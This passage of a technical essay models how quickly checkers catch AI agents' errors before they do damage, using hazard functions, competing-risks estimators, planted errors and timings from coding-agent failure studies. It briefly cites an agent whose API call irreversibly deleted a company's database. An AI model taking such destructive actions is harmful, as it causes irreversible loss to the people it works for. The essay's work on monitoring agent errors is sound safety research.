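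By definition, no run in the chain can leave the irreversibly failed state, but that state is hard to identify in recorded runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work on the command line, notes that its "unrecoverable" label means only that the researchers did not see the agent recover. Some of those agents might have recovered with more steps or a better checker, so a value of b taken from such labels can be too high.

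The chain also allows only one error at a time. In 34 of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found a second, causally independent fault that contributed to the failure. Correcting one of two errors does not return the run to the clean state, though it may look like a success in the log. Their sample contains only failures, so it can't show how common double errors are in ordinary runs, but it suggests that r should count complete repairs, not individual fixes.

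Finally, recovery may get harder after a failed attempt. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a system for editing code, running GPT-4, which is now an old model. SWE-agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent after one edit had failed. Harder tasks probably account for part of the drop, since they produce more failed edits. If the failed edit itself also causes part of the drop, a constant r overstates the chance of recovering from the errors that have been open longest.

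## How the shapes of the two hazards change the result

The formula pδ/(δ + η) uses only p and two averages, because a constant hazard is fully determined by its average. Real hazards can rise and fall over time, so two agents with the same averages can have very different coverage. In the table below, errors take 5 steps on average to do damage, and the checker eventually finds every error, so p is 1. A fixed time is the same for every error. Time is continuous, so the order of events within a step does not matter.

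| Detection time | Damage time | c if detection takes 10 steps on average | c if detection takes 1 step on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | Constant hazard | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Constant hazard | Fixed | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Fixed | Constant hazard | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 0 | 1 |

With the slow checker, if both times are fixed, every error does damage five steps before the checker gets to it, so coverage c is zero. If detection instead has a constant hazard of 0.1 per step and damage still happens at step 5, the checker flags 39 percent of errors in time (1 − e^(−0.5)). If damage also has a constant hazard, some errors stay repairable long after step 5, but without detection 63 percent would have done damage by then. The early losses outweigh the late gains, and c falls to 0.33.

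A checker that always takes exactly 10 steps catches only the errors that stay repairable for at least 10 steps, which is twice the average time. With a constant damage hazard, the share of errors it catches is e^(−2), or about 0.14.

With fixed times, the quick checker flags every error before it does damage, so variation can only lower its coverage. If damage always comes at five steps, a constant detection hazard leaves only 0.7 percent of errors unflagged by then. A constant damage hazard lowers coverage more, because 18 percent of errors do damage within the first step. Under that hazard, the quick checker's coverage is almost the same whether its own delay is fixed (0.82) or variable (0.83), but switching from a fixed to a variable delay more than doubles the slow checker's coverage.

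### Rising and falling hazards

Between a constant hazard and a fixed time lie many other shapes. Engineers often describe them with the Weibull family of distributions, whose survival function is

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k).

The scale λ stretches or compresses time. The hazard is (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1), so it falls over time if the shape k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1 and rises if k is above 1. As k grows very large, nearly all the events happen close to time λ, which then acts almost like a fixed deadline.

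All of these shapes are plausible for an agent's errors. The damage hazard falls if an error tends to cause damage soon or not at all, as when the agent's next action needs a wrong value but later actions probably won't. It stays roughly constant if the agent is about equally likely to send an email at any step. It rises if the agent keeps copying the wrong value, since each copy gives the error another way to have an outside effect. The made-up hazard for refund errors rose in this way, from 0 at step 1 to 0.5 at steps 4 and 5. An undo window or a scheduled payment sets a fixed deadline, provided that the time is counted from the error's onset.

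A falling hazard in a log does not necessarily mean that each error's hazard falls over time, because a mixture of fast and slow errors, each with a constant hazard, produces the same pattern.

In the next table, the mean damage time stays at 5 steps and only the shape k changes. The scale λ is 2.5 steps for k = 0.5, 5 steps for k = 1 and 5.64 steps for k = 2. The checker has a constant hazard throughout.

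| Damage hazard | Errors that do damage in the first step | Still repairable after 10 steps | c, mean detection 10 steps | c, mean detection 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 47% | 14% | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 18% | 14% | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Rising (k = 2) | 3% | 4% | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Fixed deadline | 0% | 0% | 0.39 | 0.99 |

Both checkers do worst under the falling hazard. Half of its errors do damage within 1.2 steps, and a few very late ones bring the average up to 5. The extra time before those late errors do damage is of little use to the quick checker, which would have caught them anyway. It does badly because 47 percent of the errors do damage in the first step.

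The quick checker also loses more coverage than the slow one when the damage hazard changes from constant to falling (0.24 against 0.09). Fast detection makes the shape of the detection times unimportant, but the shape of the damage times still matters. For a quick checker, the share of errors that do damage within the first step or two is a much better summary than the average damage time.

### Errors that do damage at once

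Every Weibull curve starts at 1, so it allows a little time to catch even the most urgent errors. But some agent errors leave no time, and the call that deleted PocketOS's database was one of them if we count only restores that the customer could perform.

Let m be the share of errors that do damage at the moment they occur, and let c₁ be the coverage of the others. A detector that runs after the action cannot help with the first group, so

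c = (1 − m) × c₁.

Since c₁ is at most 1, coverage cannot exceed 1 − m, however fast and thorough the detector is. If m is 0.2 and the other errors have the constant hazards above, the quick checker's coverage falls from 0.83 to 0.67. Making the checker ten times faster raises coverage to 0.78, and no further increase in speed can raise it above 0.80. Adding a check before the action that stops half of the instant errors would raise coverage from 0.67 to 0.77 with the original checker's speed unchanged.

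The share of errors that leave no time to recover may be large. In the failed coding runs that *Failure as a Process* examined, 39 percent of decisive errors left no step in which to recover, so a detector that acts only after an error would catch at most 61 percent of them in time. Those runs contain only errors that nobody repaired, so the share among all errors is probably smaller.

### Hazards that keep a constant ratio

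The shapes of the two hazards don't affect the share of findable errors caught in time if the detection hazard is always r times the damage hazard, even as both rise and fall. If an error is still open, meaning that nobody has flagged it and it has done no damage, the odds that detection comes before damage are r to 1, no matter how much time has passed. The share caught in time is therefore r/(1 + r).

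The formula shows the same thing. Let h(t) be the damage hazard and Q(t) the share of findable errors still open at time t. Detection removes errors from Q at the rate r h(t) Q(t), and damage removes them at the rate h(t) Q(t). Detection is thus responsible for r/(1 + r) of the removals at every moment. If every findable error eventually leaves Q one way or the other, adding up over all time gives

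c = p × r/(1 + r).

The constant-hazard formula is the special case in which r is δ/η.

The ratio of the two hazards is quite likely to be constant when both depend on what the agent does. Suppose a checker examines each action and each action carries some risk of damage. If the agent spends 20 minutes waiting for a program to finish, both hazards drop to zero during the wait and then return together. The pause complicates the hazards' shapes when they are measured in minutes, but coverage is the same as if the agent had never paused. This is another reason to count actions as well as minutes.

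The ratio of the two averages is not enough to determine c, though. If both times follow Weibull distributions with the same k, the ratio of the detection hazard to the damage hazard is constant, and it equals the mean damage time divided by the mean detection time, raised to the power k. With means of 5 and 10 steps, c is 0.41 for k = 0.5, 0.33 for k = 1 and 0.20 for k = 2. As k grows, both times approach fixed values and c approaches zero.

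### Why uneven detection times can help

The fixed delay of 10 steps gave a coverage of 0.14. With the same mean delay, a constant detection hazard gave 0.33 and a falling one (k = 0.5) gave 0.55. Coverage rises because early detections are worth much more than late ones when the damage hazard is constant.

An error flagged after D steps is still repairable with probability e^(−ηD), so coverage is the average of that quantity over all errors, with the errors the checker never finds counted as zero. Take two errors that the checker flags after d steps, then move one flag a steps earlier and the other a steps later. The mean delay stays the same, but the sum of the two probabilities changes from 2e^(−ηd) to

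e^(−ηd) × (e^(ηa) + e^(−ηa)).

The bracket is a positive number plus its reciprocal, which is always at least 2, so the change can only help. With η = 0.2, the average is 0.14 for two flags at step 10, 0.21 for flags at steps 5 and 15, and 0.51 for flags at steps 0 and 20.

Jensen's inequality generalizes this argument. The average value of a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, is at least its value at the average input. For a checker that finds every error, this means c ≥ e^(−η × mean delay). Equality holds only when the delay never varies, so a fixed delay gives the lowest c for a given mean.

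"More variable" has to mean that some detections have moved apart in this way, because a larger variance is not enough. A checker could flag 199 of 200 errors at step 9 and the last one at step 209. Its mean delay would still be 10, and its variance would be 199, about twice that of the checker that flags at step 0 or step 20. Yet its coverage would be only 0.16, because nearly all its detections come one step before the mean, which gains little.

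The result also holds if the damage hazard falls over time, because the survival function is then convex too. The result can fail when the hazard rises, and it fails badly near a deadline. For example, if all damage occurs at step 5, a checker that always takes 4 steps catches every error in time. A checker that takes 2 steps half the time and 6 steps otherwise also averages 4 steps, but it catches only half of them.

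By contrast, more variable damage times reduce coverage when detection has a constant hazard, because the extra early damage lowers coverage more than the extra late damage raises it. This is why coverage improves down each column of the table of damage shapes, as damage times become less variable.

None of this justifies scheduling checks at random. Suppose a checker runs once every 20 steps and finds any error present. An error can begin at any point between two checks, so the delay ranges from 0 to 20 steps, with a mean of 10. With η = 0.2, c is about 0.25. Running the same number of checks at random moments gives a constant detection hazard of 0.05, and c falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.2) = 0.20. Random checks have more variable delays, but their mean delay is 20 steps, because an error is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one.

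### When one detection curve lies above another

Regular checks beat random ones here whatever the damage hazard, because after any number of steps they have found a larger share of the errors. After t steps, the regular schedule has found a share t/20, reaching all of them at step 20, while the random schedule has found 1 − e^(−t/20).

Coverage is the average of the detection curve F(t) over the times at which errors do damage. If one checker's curve is at least as high as another's at every time, then it is at least as high at each of those damage times, so its average is at least as high as well. Errors that never do damage count at each curve's final value, and the same comparison applies to them. In symbols, if F₁(t) ≥ F₂(t) for all t, then

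c₁ = E[F₁(H)] ≥ E[F₂(H)] = c₂,

where H is the damage time and E stands for the average over errors. The shape of the damage hazard can change the size of the difference, but not its direction.

Some decisions therefore don't require damage data. Adding a second checker while keeping the first, or running the same checker earlier, never lowers the detection curve, so coverage will not fall. False alarms and cost may still rise. A response delay that is the same for both checkers shifts both curves to the right equally and does not change their order.

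If the two checkers' detection curves cross, we can't tell which checker is better without knowing when damage occurs. Suppose the second checker has found fewer errors than the first by step 3 but more by step 8. The second would be better if all damage came at step 8, but worse if it all came at step 3.

Like the coverage integral, the proof assumes that detection and damage times are independent. Without independence, a checker with the higher curve overall could still do worse if it were slow on the errors that do damage first. To rule that out, its curve would have to be higher both among errors that do damage early and among those that do it late.

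### Why shape mattered little in hardware

All this seems to conflict with findings from the 1990s at LAAS-CNRS, a French public research laboratory. Arlat and Crouzet examined data from fault-injection experiments and proposed several models of coverage latency, the time a system takes to handle a fault. Only some of these models had a constant hazard. They found that latency can greatly affect dependability, but that the shape of its distribution has only a minor effect in practical systems with high final coverage. They therefore proposed a simple model with a constant hazard.

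The two findings are compatible, and the condition that reconciles them is that damage is slow relative to detection. For any positive x, e^(−x) lies between 1 − x and 1 − x + x²/2. With a constant damage hazard, coverage is therefore at least

p × (1 − η × mean delay),

and the amount by which it exceeds this is at most pη²/2 times the average squared delay. The mean is taken over the errors that the checker can find. This is the approximation that Arlat and colleagues used, except that they did not multiply the loss by p. The shape of the distribution enters only through the terms it drops, which depend on the average squared delay, the average cubed delay and so on, and those are tiny if η times the mean delay is small.

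In Geist's processor example, η times the mean delay is about 3.5 billionths, so replacing a fixed recovery time with a constant recovery hazard would change coverage by about 6 parts in a billion billion.

Latency can still matter greatly in such systems, because the share of faults they fail to detect is also very small. Suppose p is 0.9999 and η times the mean delay is 0.001. The system then loses ten times as many faults to lateness as to incomplete detection, so halving the delay is well worth the effort. Replacing a fixed delay with a constant-hazard delay of the same mean would change coverage by only about half a millionth.

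High final coverage and slow damage are different conditions, but they usually occur together in hardware. Arlat and Crouzet also varied only the shape of the latency distribution. In the standard hardware models, the second fault arrives at a constant rate, independent of the first. An agent's error can have a damage hazard that falls steeply after the first step. Even a quick checker's coverage then depends on the shape of that hazard, as the drop from 0.83 to 0.59 shows.

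### Which case agents are in

If x is η times the mean delay, the share of findable errors caught in time is e^(−x) with a fixed delay and 1/(1 + x) with a constant detection hazard. Comparing the two is a quick test of whether the shape of the distribution of detection times matters.

| η × mean delay | Fixed delay | Constant detection hazard | 1 − η × mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
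| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.33 | −1 |

The hardware approximation is good in the first row and acceptable in the second. In the last row it gives negative coverage, which is meaningless.

The limited timing evidence puts coding agents near the bottom of the table if detection depends on a visible sign of trouble. In *Failure as a Process*, the median decisive error left one step for recovery, and visible signs typically appeared about ten steps after the error.

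A different measurement gives a somewhat longer window. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent many times from intermediate steps of 47 of its failed runs to estimate its chance of success from each step. That chance had almost vanished a median of 6 steps after its largest drop. In 17 of the runs, at least half of the loss came at a single step, and in the other 30 it was more gradual. These estimates assume the agent gets no help. A checker that told it what was wrong might still have saved some runs after that point, so the checker's deadline may be later.

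As a rough illustration, a constant damage hazard with a median of 6 steps has a mean of about 8.7. If detection takes 10 steps on average, x is about 1.2, and coverage is 0.32 with a fixed delay and 0.46 with a constant detection hazard. If detection takes one step on average, coverage is 0.89 and 0.90. So a team that checks every step and pauses the agent as soon as the checker raises a flag can probably ignore the shape of its detection times. The shape of the damage hazard still matters, because these figures assume that it is constant and that no damage is instant, and both assumptions look doubtful for agents.

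Two actions by the same agent can also fall under different cases. Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour undo window for deletions, but its API had none. If PocketOS's database had been deleted through the dashboard, the founder's alert would have used up about ten minutes of that window, and neither hazard's shape would have made much difference.

Each route by which an agent can affect the outside world therefore needs its own comparison between the time available for a repair and the total delay before the correction takes effect, including any wait for a person. An error on a route with a long undo window resembles a hardware fault. Where the two times are similar, estimating coverage requires the full distributions of both, not just their averages.

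## Estimating both clocks from logs

A log rarely shows both the detection time and the damage time for the same error. If someone corrects the refund figure at step 9, nobody learns when the email would have gone out. If the run stops at step 10 with the figure still wrong and the email unsent, the log shows neither time. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with patients who die of one disease before developing another. They call this competing risks, and their methods work on agents' logs with few changes.

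### One row for each error

The analyst makes one row for each error, recording which event came first (correction, damage, or the end of observation) and the number of steps from onset to that event. An error is censored if observation ends before correction or damage. If the row uses the time when the correction took effect, rather than when the error was flagged, the data already include the response delay and the result estimates effective coverage directly.

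An agent may also repair an error without mentioning it. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents recover from their own errors, marks recognition and recovery separately because a log can show a repair without showing when the agent recognized the error. The time of the repair is enough for estimating the clocks.

Damage that occurs at the same moment as the wrong action has a duration of zero. Some statistical programs drop rows with zero duration, which would remove the errors that leave no time for a repair.

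Censoring is harmless if knowing that observation has ended doesn't change the hazard (Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher, 2025, *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*). A step limit fixed in advance usually meets this condition, but letting an agent stop when its work looks finished probably doesn't, because the errors in those runs may be harder to notice than the ones in runs that continue. If nobody checks the work after the run ends, an open error can no longer be detected, so the end of the run is better treated as a third type of event, besides detection and damage.

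### The cumulative incidence of detection

Suppose a log contains 100 errors, and every correction takes effect as soon as the checker flags the error. The detection hazard at each step is the number of errors detected in that step divided by the number still open when the step begins.

| Step | Open at start | Detected | Damaged | Runs that end | Share still open at start | Detection hazard | Share detected at this step |
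|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The checker can detect an error at step 2 only if the error is still open after step 1, so step 2 adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The last column adds up to 0.35. This is the cumulative incidence of detection at step 3, the probability that detection has happened by then and damage has not come first. In symbols, if n(s) errors are open at the start of step s, and d(s) of them are detected and a(s) do damage, then

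I(t) = sum over s ≤ t of O(s − 1) × d(s)/n(s),

where O is the share still open, which starts at 1 and shrinks by the factor 1 − (d(s) + a(s))/n(s) at each step. Statisticians call this the Aalen-Johansen estimator. The same calculation for damage gives 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45, and the remaining 0.20 are the errors whose runs ended. Coverage over unlimited time would lie between 0.35 and 0.55, depending on what would have happened to those 20.

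Counting 35 detections among 100 errors gives the same answer, because no run ended before step 3. The estimator becomes useful when runs end at different times. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors left after step 1 are in runs that end there, and the hazards stay the same. Step 2 then begins with 30 errors. The checker detects 6 of them, and 9 do damage. Step 3 begins with 15, and the checker detects 3. Counting detections among all 100 errors now gives 29 percent. Leaving out the censored errors gives 29 in 68, or 43 percent. The Aalen-Johansen estimate is still 35 percent.

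### Treating damaged errors as censored

Multiplying together one minus the hazard at each step gave the survival function for refund errors. The same calculation on data is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which is correct when only one type of event can end the wait. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applies it to 84,540 runs in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or keep waiting for a larger one. Taking the reward was the only event studied, so the only censored runs were those in which the agent waited to the end.

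An easy way to estimate the detection curve is to treat an error as censored if it does damage before the checker detects it. In the 100-error example, the estimated share of errors not yet detected then falls by a fifth at each of the three steps, to 0.8³ = 0.512. The analyst would therefore report that the checker catches 49 percent of errors, when it caught 35 percent.

An error that has already done damage is different from one whose run stopped. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from a registry of 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that often leads to blood cancer. One patient was alive without cancer after 509 months, and another died without cancer after 522 months. The Kaplan-Meier calculation treats the two in the same way, although the second patient can no longer develop cancer.

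Counting damaged errors as censored gives the right detection hazard, as Beyersmann and colleagues prove, because those errors leave the group of open errors at the same moment either way. The mistake is to then convert the detection hazard into a probability without using the damage hazard.

The 49 percent estimates the share of errors the checker would have found by step 3 if damage had never interrupted it. This is F(3), the value of the detection curve at step 3, which goes into the coverage integral. It is useful for comparing checkers only if the two clocks are independent. It also depends on the order of events within a step. The calculation assumes that the checker looked at all 100 errors in step 1 before any did damage. If the checker runs after the action, it found 20 of the 70 errors left, and the same log gives an F(3) of 59 percent. Cumulative incidence is 35 percent in either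 order.

The gap between the two numbers widens as damage gets faster. If the checker can find every error and both hazards are constant, the Kaplan-Meier figure approaches 100 percent whatever the damage hazard is, while true coverage is δ/(δ + η). A team that reports the Kaplan-Meier figure as coverage might remove the delay on its agent's emails and see no change in the reported number. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials*, a simulation study, recommends a competing-risks analysis if competing events are at least as common as the event of interest or if their share exceeds 10 percent. The example, with 45 damaged and 35 detected errors, meets both criteria.

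### Why first events cannot show independence

Cumulative incidence describes the system as it ran, and estimating it requires no assumption about whether the clocks are independent. But a team also wants to predict what an earlier check would catch, or how soon the agent would do damage without a checker. A log that records only whichever came first, detection or damage, doesn't contain the times needed for those predictions.

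The log doesn't show when the checker would have found the 45 errors that did damage. It might have found all of them one step later, or never found any, and the log would be the same. The share of errors the checker would have found by step 3 if none had done damage could therefore be anywhere from 35 to 80 percent. Assuming that detection and damage times are independent gives 49 percent, but the log gives no reason to prefer that value. *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1995) describes general limits of this kind.

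Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that more data does not solve this problem. For any pattern of first events, some pair of independent clocks reproduces the pattern exactly. A good fit from an independent model is therefore no evidence that the clocks are independent.

Tsiatis illustrates this with two causes of death, and the numbers carry over if one is detection, with a constant hazard of 0.1, and the other is damage, with a hazard of 0.2. The probability that detection takes longer than t steps and damage longer than u steps is

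e^(−0.1t − 0.2u − θtu),

where θ links the two clocks. Without damage, the checker would find 39 percent of errors by step 5, whatever θ is. An analyst who had unlimited data on first events and assumed independence would calculate 53 percent if θ is 0.02 and 83 percent if θ is 0.1.

Assuming independence can also make damage look slower than it is. Suppose first events have a constant total hazard of 0.3 per step, and one in three is damage, however long the error has been open. Under independence, the damage hazard is 0.1, so the mean time to damage without a checker is 10 steps. Bedford and Meilijson show that if the damage hazard is constant, every value from 0.1 to just under 0.3 fits the same data. The true mean could then be little more than 3 steps, and the 10 steps estimated under independence is the longest it could be.

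They think independence can be reasonable when the causes are unrelated, such as a power cut and an internal fault in a machine. It is much less reasonable for maintenance, since a good engineer services a part that looks likely to fail. A similar problem arises when a checker targets an agent's riskiest actions.

### A detector that is always one step late

Suppose damage has a constant hazard with a mean time of 5 steps, and the detector reacts only to consequences, such as a customer's reply to a wrong email. It always fires one step after the damage. Its mean detection time is therefore 6 steps, which looks good when damage takes 5 steps on average.

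An analyst who measures the two times separately and puts them into the coverage integral gets about 0.41, but the true coverage is zero because every detection comes too late. The integral treats the two times as independent. Two independent times with the same distribution are equally likely to be the shorter, which gives one half, and the extra step multiplies this by e^(−0.2).

The opposite case is a gate that inspects each risky action just before it takes effect and stops every wrong one. Its mean detection time is 5 steps, only one step away from the useless detector's. The integral gives a coverage of 0.5, but the true coverage is 1.

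A log of whichever event came first would reveal the late detector at once, since every row would end in damage. The mistake is easier to make when detection delays come from a monitoring dashboard and damage times from incident reports. One detector studied in *Failure as a Process* comes close to this case. It is a language model that reads the first part of a coding run and judges whether the run has passed the point of no return. Its alarms were right 82 percent of the time, but its median lead over that point was zero steps, and it flagged between 3.7 and 8.7 percent of failures before it. Part of this lateness arises because the researchers had asked the model to recognise runs that were already lost.

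Dependence is usually milder than this. Suppose that half of all errors are easy to find, with a detection hazard of 0.5, and half are hard to find, with a hazard of 0.1. Suppose also that the damage hazard is 0.2 for half of all errors and 0.02 for the other half. Coverage is 0.77 if the easy errors do damage quickly and the hard ones slowly, 0.65 if the reverse is true, and 0.71 if the two properties are unrelated. The separate distributions of detection and damage times are the same in all three cases. Estimating coverage separately for each kind of error removes this dependence, if the log records which kind each error is.

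### Why pooled hazards fall

Mixing different kinds of error also distorts the shape of the hazard. Suppose half the errors have a damage hazard of 0.5 per step, because the agent is about to use the wrong value, and the other half have a hazard of 0.05. The combined hazard over the first five steps is 0.28, 0.21, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.08. It falls because the high-hazard errors do their damage early and leave mostly low-hazard ones, even though the hazard of each individual error stays constant.

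If every error is most dangerous just after it occurs, all errors need an early check. If the log mixes errors that do damage quickly with errors that do it slowly, the team may be able to find out which actions lead to the fast kind, gate those actions, and leave the others to a slower check.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that the same problem affects studies of task failure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, plots an agent's chance of completing a task against the time a human needs for it. Several analysts fitted survival curves to this plot and concluded that an agent's hazard of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the same curve can also arise when each task has its own constant hazard, or when hazards rise during tasks. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, the fitted Weibull curve had a shape k of 0.53, which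 would normally suggest a steeply falling hazard.

We can tell these cases apart by running the same task repeatedly. If a task has a constant hazard λ and length t, an agent completes it in one run with probability e^(−λt) and in both of two independent runs with probability e^(−2λt). The second probability is also the chance of completing a task of length 2t with the same hazard in one run. This equality holds for every λ, so it also holds after averaging over tasks. If the hazard rises within a task, two successes at length t are as likely as one success at some length shorter than 2t. If the hazard falls, that length is longer than 2t.

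A team could do the same with errors by restarting its agent twice from the same wrong state. In the mixture above, 58 percent of errors have done no damage after two steps and 44 percent have done none after four. Both restarts would therefore be free of damage after two steps in 44 percent of cases. If all errors were alike and their hazard really fell, this would happen in only about 33 percent of cases (0.58²).

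The test assumes that repeated runs of the same task are independent. Runs launched together may fail together, for example because of a server problem, and this can make a constant hazard look like a rising one. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches. Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the comparison across batches ruled out a constant or falling average hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These results rest on assumptions about the tasks that cannot be checked against the data, including that a long task behaves like a shorter one that continues.

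### Logs that contain only failures

*Failure as a Process* found that 71 percent of its 610 successful runs had recovered from at least one error. A collection of only the study's 1,184 failures would omit these roughly 430 runs. Coverage calculated only from the errors that caused those failures would be zero, because those errors were by definition not repaired.

Failed runs also make damage look faster than it is. In the earlier example with a detection hazard of 0.25 and a damage hazard of 0.1, the mean damage time is 10 steps. But an error that would do damage at step 20 appears among the failed runs only if the checker misses it for 20 steps, which is rare. Among the errors that did damage before detection, the mean damage time is 1/(0.25 + 0.1), or about 3 steps. A better checker makes this mean shorter. The median window of one step in the failed coding runs may be too short for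 the same reason, though those data can't show by how much.

Filtering on outcomes also biases estimates in Zhao's analysis. In simulations, dropping the tasks that every model or no model solved shifted the estimate of 1/k by 0.15 to 0.32, while the unfiltered estimate was off by about 0.02 at most. For agents, the remedy is to sample randomly from all runs and check the successful ones for errors too.

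A log built from a checker's alarms contains only the errors the checker found, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of errors the checker misses.

### What planted errors add

Planting errors, as Arlat and colleagues did with hardware faults, solves several of these problems. The team planting them knows the exact onset of each error and the total number, including those nobody notices. It can also run the agent in a sealed copy of its environment, with a simulated outbox, and let the checker record its flags without acting on them. Each error then continues until it does damage, so the log contains both the detection time and the damage time for the same error, and a detector that is always one step late would be obvious.

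Planted errors may not resemble real ones. A wrong number inserted into a spreadsheet may contradict the agent's own notes, while a number the agent misread will agree with them and be harder to notice. The mix of planted errors may also be unrealistic. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that most failures in its collection were wrong decisions rather than wrong clicks. In two other collections, an estimated 84 and 71 percent of errors were mistakes in execution.

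A team can correct for a difference in mix between planted and real errors if it estimates coverage for each kind of error. Suppose a checker catches 80 percent of execution errors in time but only 20 percent of wrong decisions. If 80 percent of the planted errors are execution errors, measured coverage is 68 percent. If only 30 percent of the real errors are execution errors, true coverage is 38 percent. Replaying real errors from a saved state is less artificial than planting them, and *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* provides test states of this kind with human-checked labels.

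### How many errors a small team needs

If no run ends early, cumulative incidence is a simple proportion, and its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly I ± 1.96 × √(I(1 − I)/n), where I is the estimate and n is the number of errors.

| Errors in the log | Interval around an estimate of 35% |
|---|---|
| 30 | 18% to 52% |
| 100 | 26% to 44% |
| 400 | 30% to 40% |
| 1,000 | 32% to 38% |

With 100 errors, a team can distinguish a checker that catches a third of errors from one that catches two thirds, but not from one that catches 40 percent. The shape of the hazards is much harder to estimate. In the example, only 25 errors were still open at step 3, so the interval for the detection hazard at that step is about 4 to 36 percent. If a team plants 30 errors and sees no late detections, the true share of late detections could still be nearly 10 percent.

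These intervals are too narrow if errors come in groups with similar outcomes. Suppose the 100 errors come from 20 tasks, five from each, and the outcomes of two errors from the same task, caught in time or not, have a correlation of 0.3. The log then contains about as much information as 45 independent errors, and the interval widens to 21–49 percent.

Zhao deals with this by resampling whole families of related tasks with replacement 1,000 times, recalculating the estimate each time. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The same procedure works for the Aalen-Johansen estimate and allows for runs that end early. With few families, the intervals can miss the true value too often. In Zhao's small simulations, 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 88 to 95 percent of cases.

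Comparing two checkers on separate sets of errors takes far more data than measuring one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 35 to 45 percent in the share of errors caught in time, a team needs about 375 independent errors for each checker. It needs fewer if both checkers run silently on the same errors. If, in every 100 errors, there are 12 that only the new checker catches in time and 2 that only the old one does, about 110 errors are enough.

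## How long coding agents' errors stay recoverable

The most detailed timings of agents' errors come from coding agents that work by typing commands in a terminal and reading the output. *Failure as a Process* covers 1,794 runs by such agents, 1,184 of which failed. The runs used seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with three scaffolds, the programs that pass a model's commands to the computer and return the output. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, where an agent passes only if the machine ends up in the right state.

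The researchers kept 89 of the benchmark's 240 tasks to compare all 21 combinations of model and scaffold on the same tasks. They left out runs that timed out or crashed. This may have removed some of the longest opportunities for repair, because an agent could still have been repairing an error when it hit the time limit.

### Three marks on each failed run

Annotators read each failed run to the end and marked three steps. The decisive error is the one that determined the failure, and it need not be the first error. Lock-in is the step after which the agent made no correct recovery. The third is the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message, if there was one.

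Here the onset is the decisive error, and the damage is lock-in, meaning the run can no longer succeed. The agents worked in containers, which are isolated copies of a computer, so these timings do not cover emails, payments or other effects on the outside world.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's directory failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong place. The annotators put lock-in at step 6, four steps after the error. The first visible sign came at step 23, when the version-control program git returned an error saying the current directory was not a repository.

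Someone watching at step 10 could probably have told the agent to move the files, so lock-in does not rule out correction from outside.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then reviewed each failed run and settled the labels. Their agreement on the three steps was at least 0.94 on weighted kappa, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and near misses get partial credit. Starting from the same draft may have raised their agreement. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had two annotators look independently for the first mistake in each run, and their kappa for the exact step was 0.73.

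### Why the difference between two medians misleads

The median failed run had 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12, and the median first visible sign at about step 16. The median window between decisive error and lock-in, when the error was still recoverable, was only one step, even though the two medians are about five steps apart. Five made-up runs show how both figures can be right.

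| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

The median error is in run C and the median lock-in is in run B, so the five-step difference between them compares two different runs. The median window is calculated from the differences within each run. For means, both methods give the same result. The mean error is at step 9.8 and the mean lock-in is at step 15.6, and the mean window is exactly the difference, 5.8 steps. But most of that mean comes from run E.

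*Failure as a Process* reports a lag of about ten steps between an error and its first visible sign. This is also a difference between two medians, and the median for first signs leaves out runs in which no sign appeared. Ten steps is therefore a poor estimate of how long a detector that waits for error messages would take to catch a typical error.

### A survival curve for the damage time

In *Failure as a Process*, 60.9 percent of decisive errors left at least one step for recovery, 43.9 percent left three or more, and 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. These figures give three points on the survival function of the damage time. The paper does not report hazards, but they can be calculated from these figures with simple arithmetic.

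| Lock-in, in steps after the error | Errors still recoverable at the start | Errors that lock in | Hazard per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same step) | 1,184 | 463 | 39% |
| 1 or 2 | 721 | 201 | 15% |
| 3 to 10 | 520 | 281 | 9% |
| More than 10 | 239 | 239 | Not known |

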